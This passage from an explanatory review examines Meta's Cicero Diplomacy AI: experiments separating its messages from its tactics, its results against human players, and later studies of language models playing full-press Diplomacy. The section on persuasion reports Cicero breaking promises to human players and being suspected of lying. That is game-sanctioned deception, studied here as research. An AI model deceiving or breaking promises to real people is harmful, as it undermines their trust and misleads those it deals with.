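*More Victories, Less Cooperation* also tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its tactics, first in games without human players. The researchers ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three that could send messages and four that could not. The three senders used ordinary English in 60 games and random messages from old games in another 60. In the remaining 60, only their messages about game actions got through.

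Messages about game actions had the best results, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers took these results as support for their view that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that the content of Cicero's messages has little effect on other copies of Cicero. The baseline was random messages rather than silence, and a person may respond to a sensible proposal differently than a copy of Cicero would. The range is also consistent with a benefit of almost one centre.

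For the 24 games with people, the researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn lasted ten minutes, twice the league's allowance, but players also had to enter their planned moves before negotiating and label every message they sent or received for honesty, about 17 labels per turn.

Cicero won 20 of these games partly because its copies held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games (59%) on average and had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Each copy won 20% of the time and each person at most 6%, so Cicero was clearly the stronger player here. It also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, by margins ranging from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

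People were better than Cicero at persuasion. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not planned before the conversation. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts with people, while people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with each other.

Some of this difference may reflect distrust of bots rather than weaker arguments. Players thought that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet when the researchers used software to detect broken promises, they found that Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. This comparison is rough, since about half of the broken promises the software flagged were false alarms.

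Cicero partly made up for its lower success rate by sending more messages. Each copy sent a human opponent about 25 messages per game, compared with 16 from another person. Around 8% of messages from both Cicero and people were attempts to persuade. Multiplying these figures by the success rates suggests that a copy of Cicero changed a person's orders about 0.22 times per game, compared with about 0.27 times for a human player.

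Turns were longer, but play typically stopped after 14 of them, a game year earlier than in the league. These results therefore give no evidence of how Cicero would manage its relationships over a long game.

A more direct way to measure the value of conversation would be to restrict Cicero's messages in games with people and see whether it won less often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* proposes five to ten such games, in which Cicero could communicate only about game actions, but gives no results.

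### Full-press research since Cicero

Later studies have mostly examined negotiation in old human games or games between programs. Li and colleagues used a language model to label eight negotiating tactics in about 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy.net. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. This is some evidence that talking helps people win, but the correlations are modest, and a player who is doing well also has more moves to discuss. The researchers also had language models write replies in 1,000 human negotiations, but did not test whether those replies would help win a game.

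Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, with three rounds of messages per turn. The games could run until 1925, about three times as long as Cicero's. No people took part, and the paper lists human opponents as future work.

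One of their results suggests that conversation can even hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Moonshot's Kimi K2 in no-press games, but the two scored about the same when they could send messages. The researchers suspect that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies.

Researchers have continued to use Diplomacy for other purposes in 2026. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a variant that rewards players for having fewer units than supply centres, in games that last only four game years. In *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026) study agents that build a model of other players' intentions as they join or leave coalitions. This is closer to the long-term view of relationships that Cicero lacked.

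As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the league test with longer turns or a later end date, or published results for a newer language model in a full-press league against people. A test with day-long turns would face the same delays that led Meta to choose blitz.
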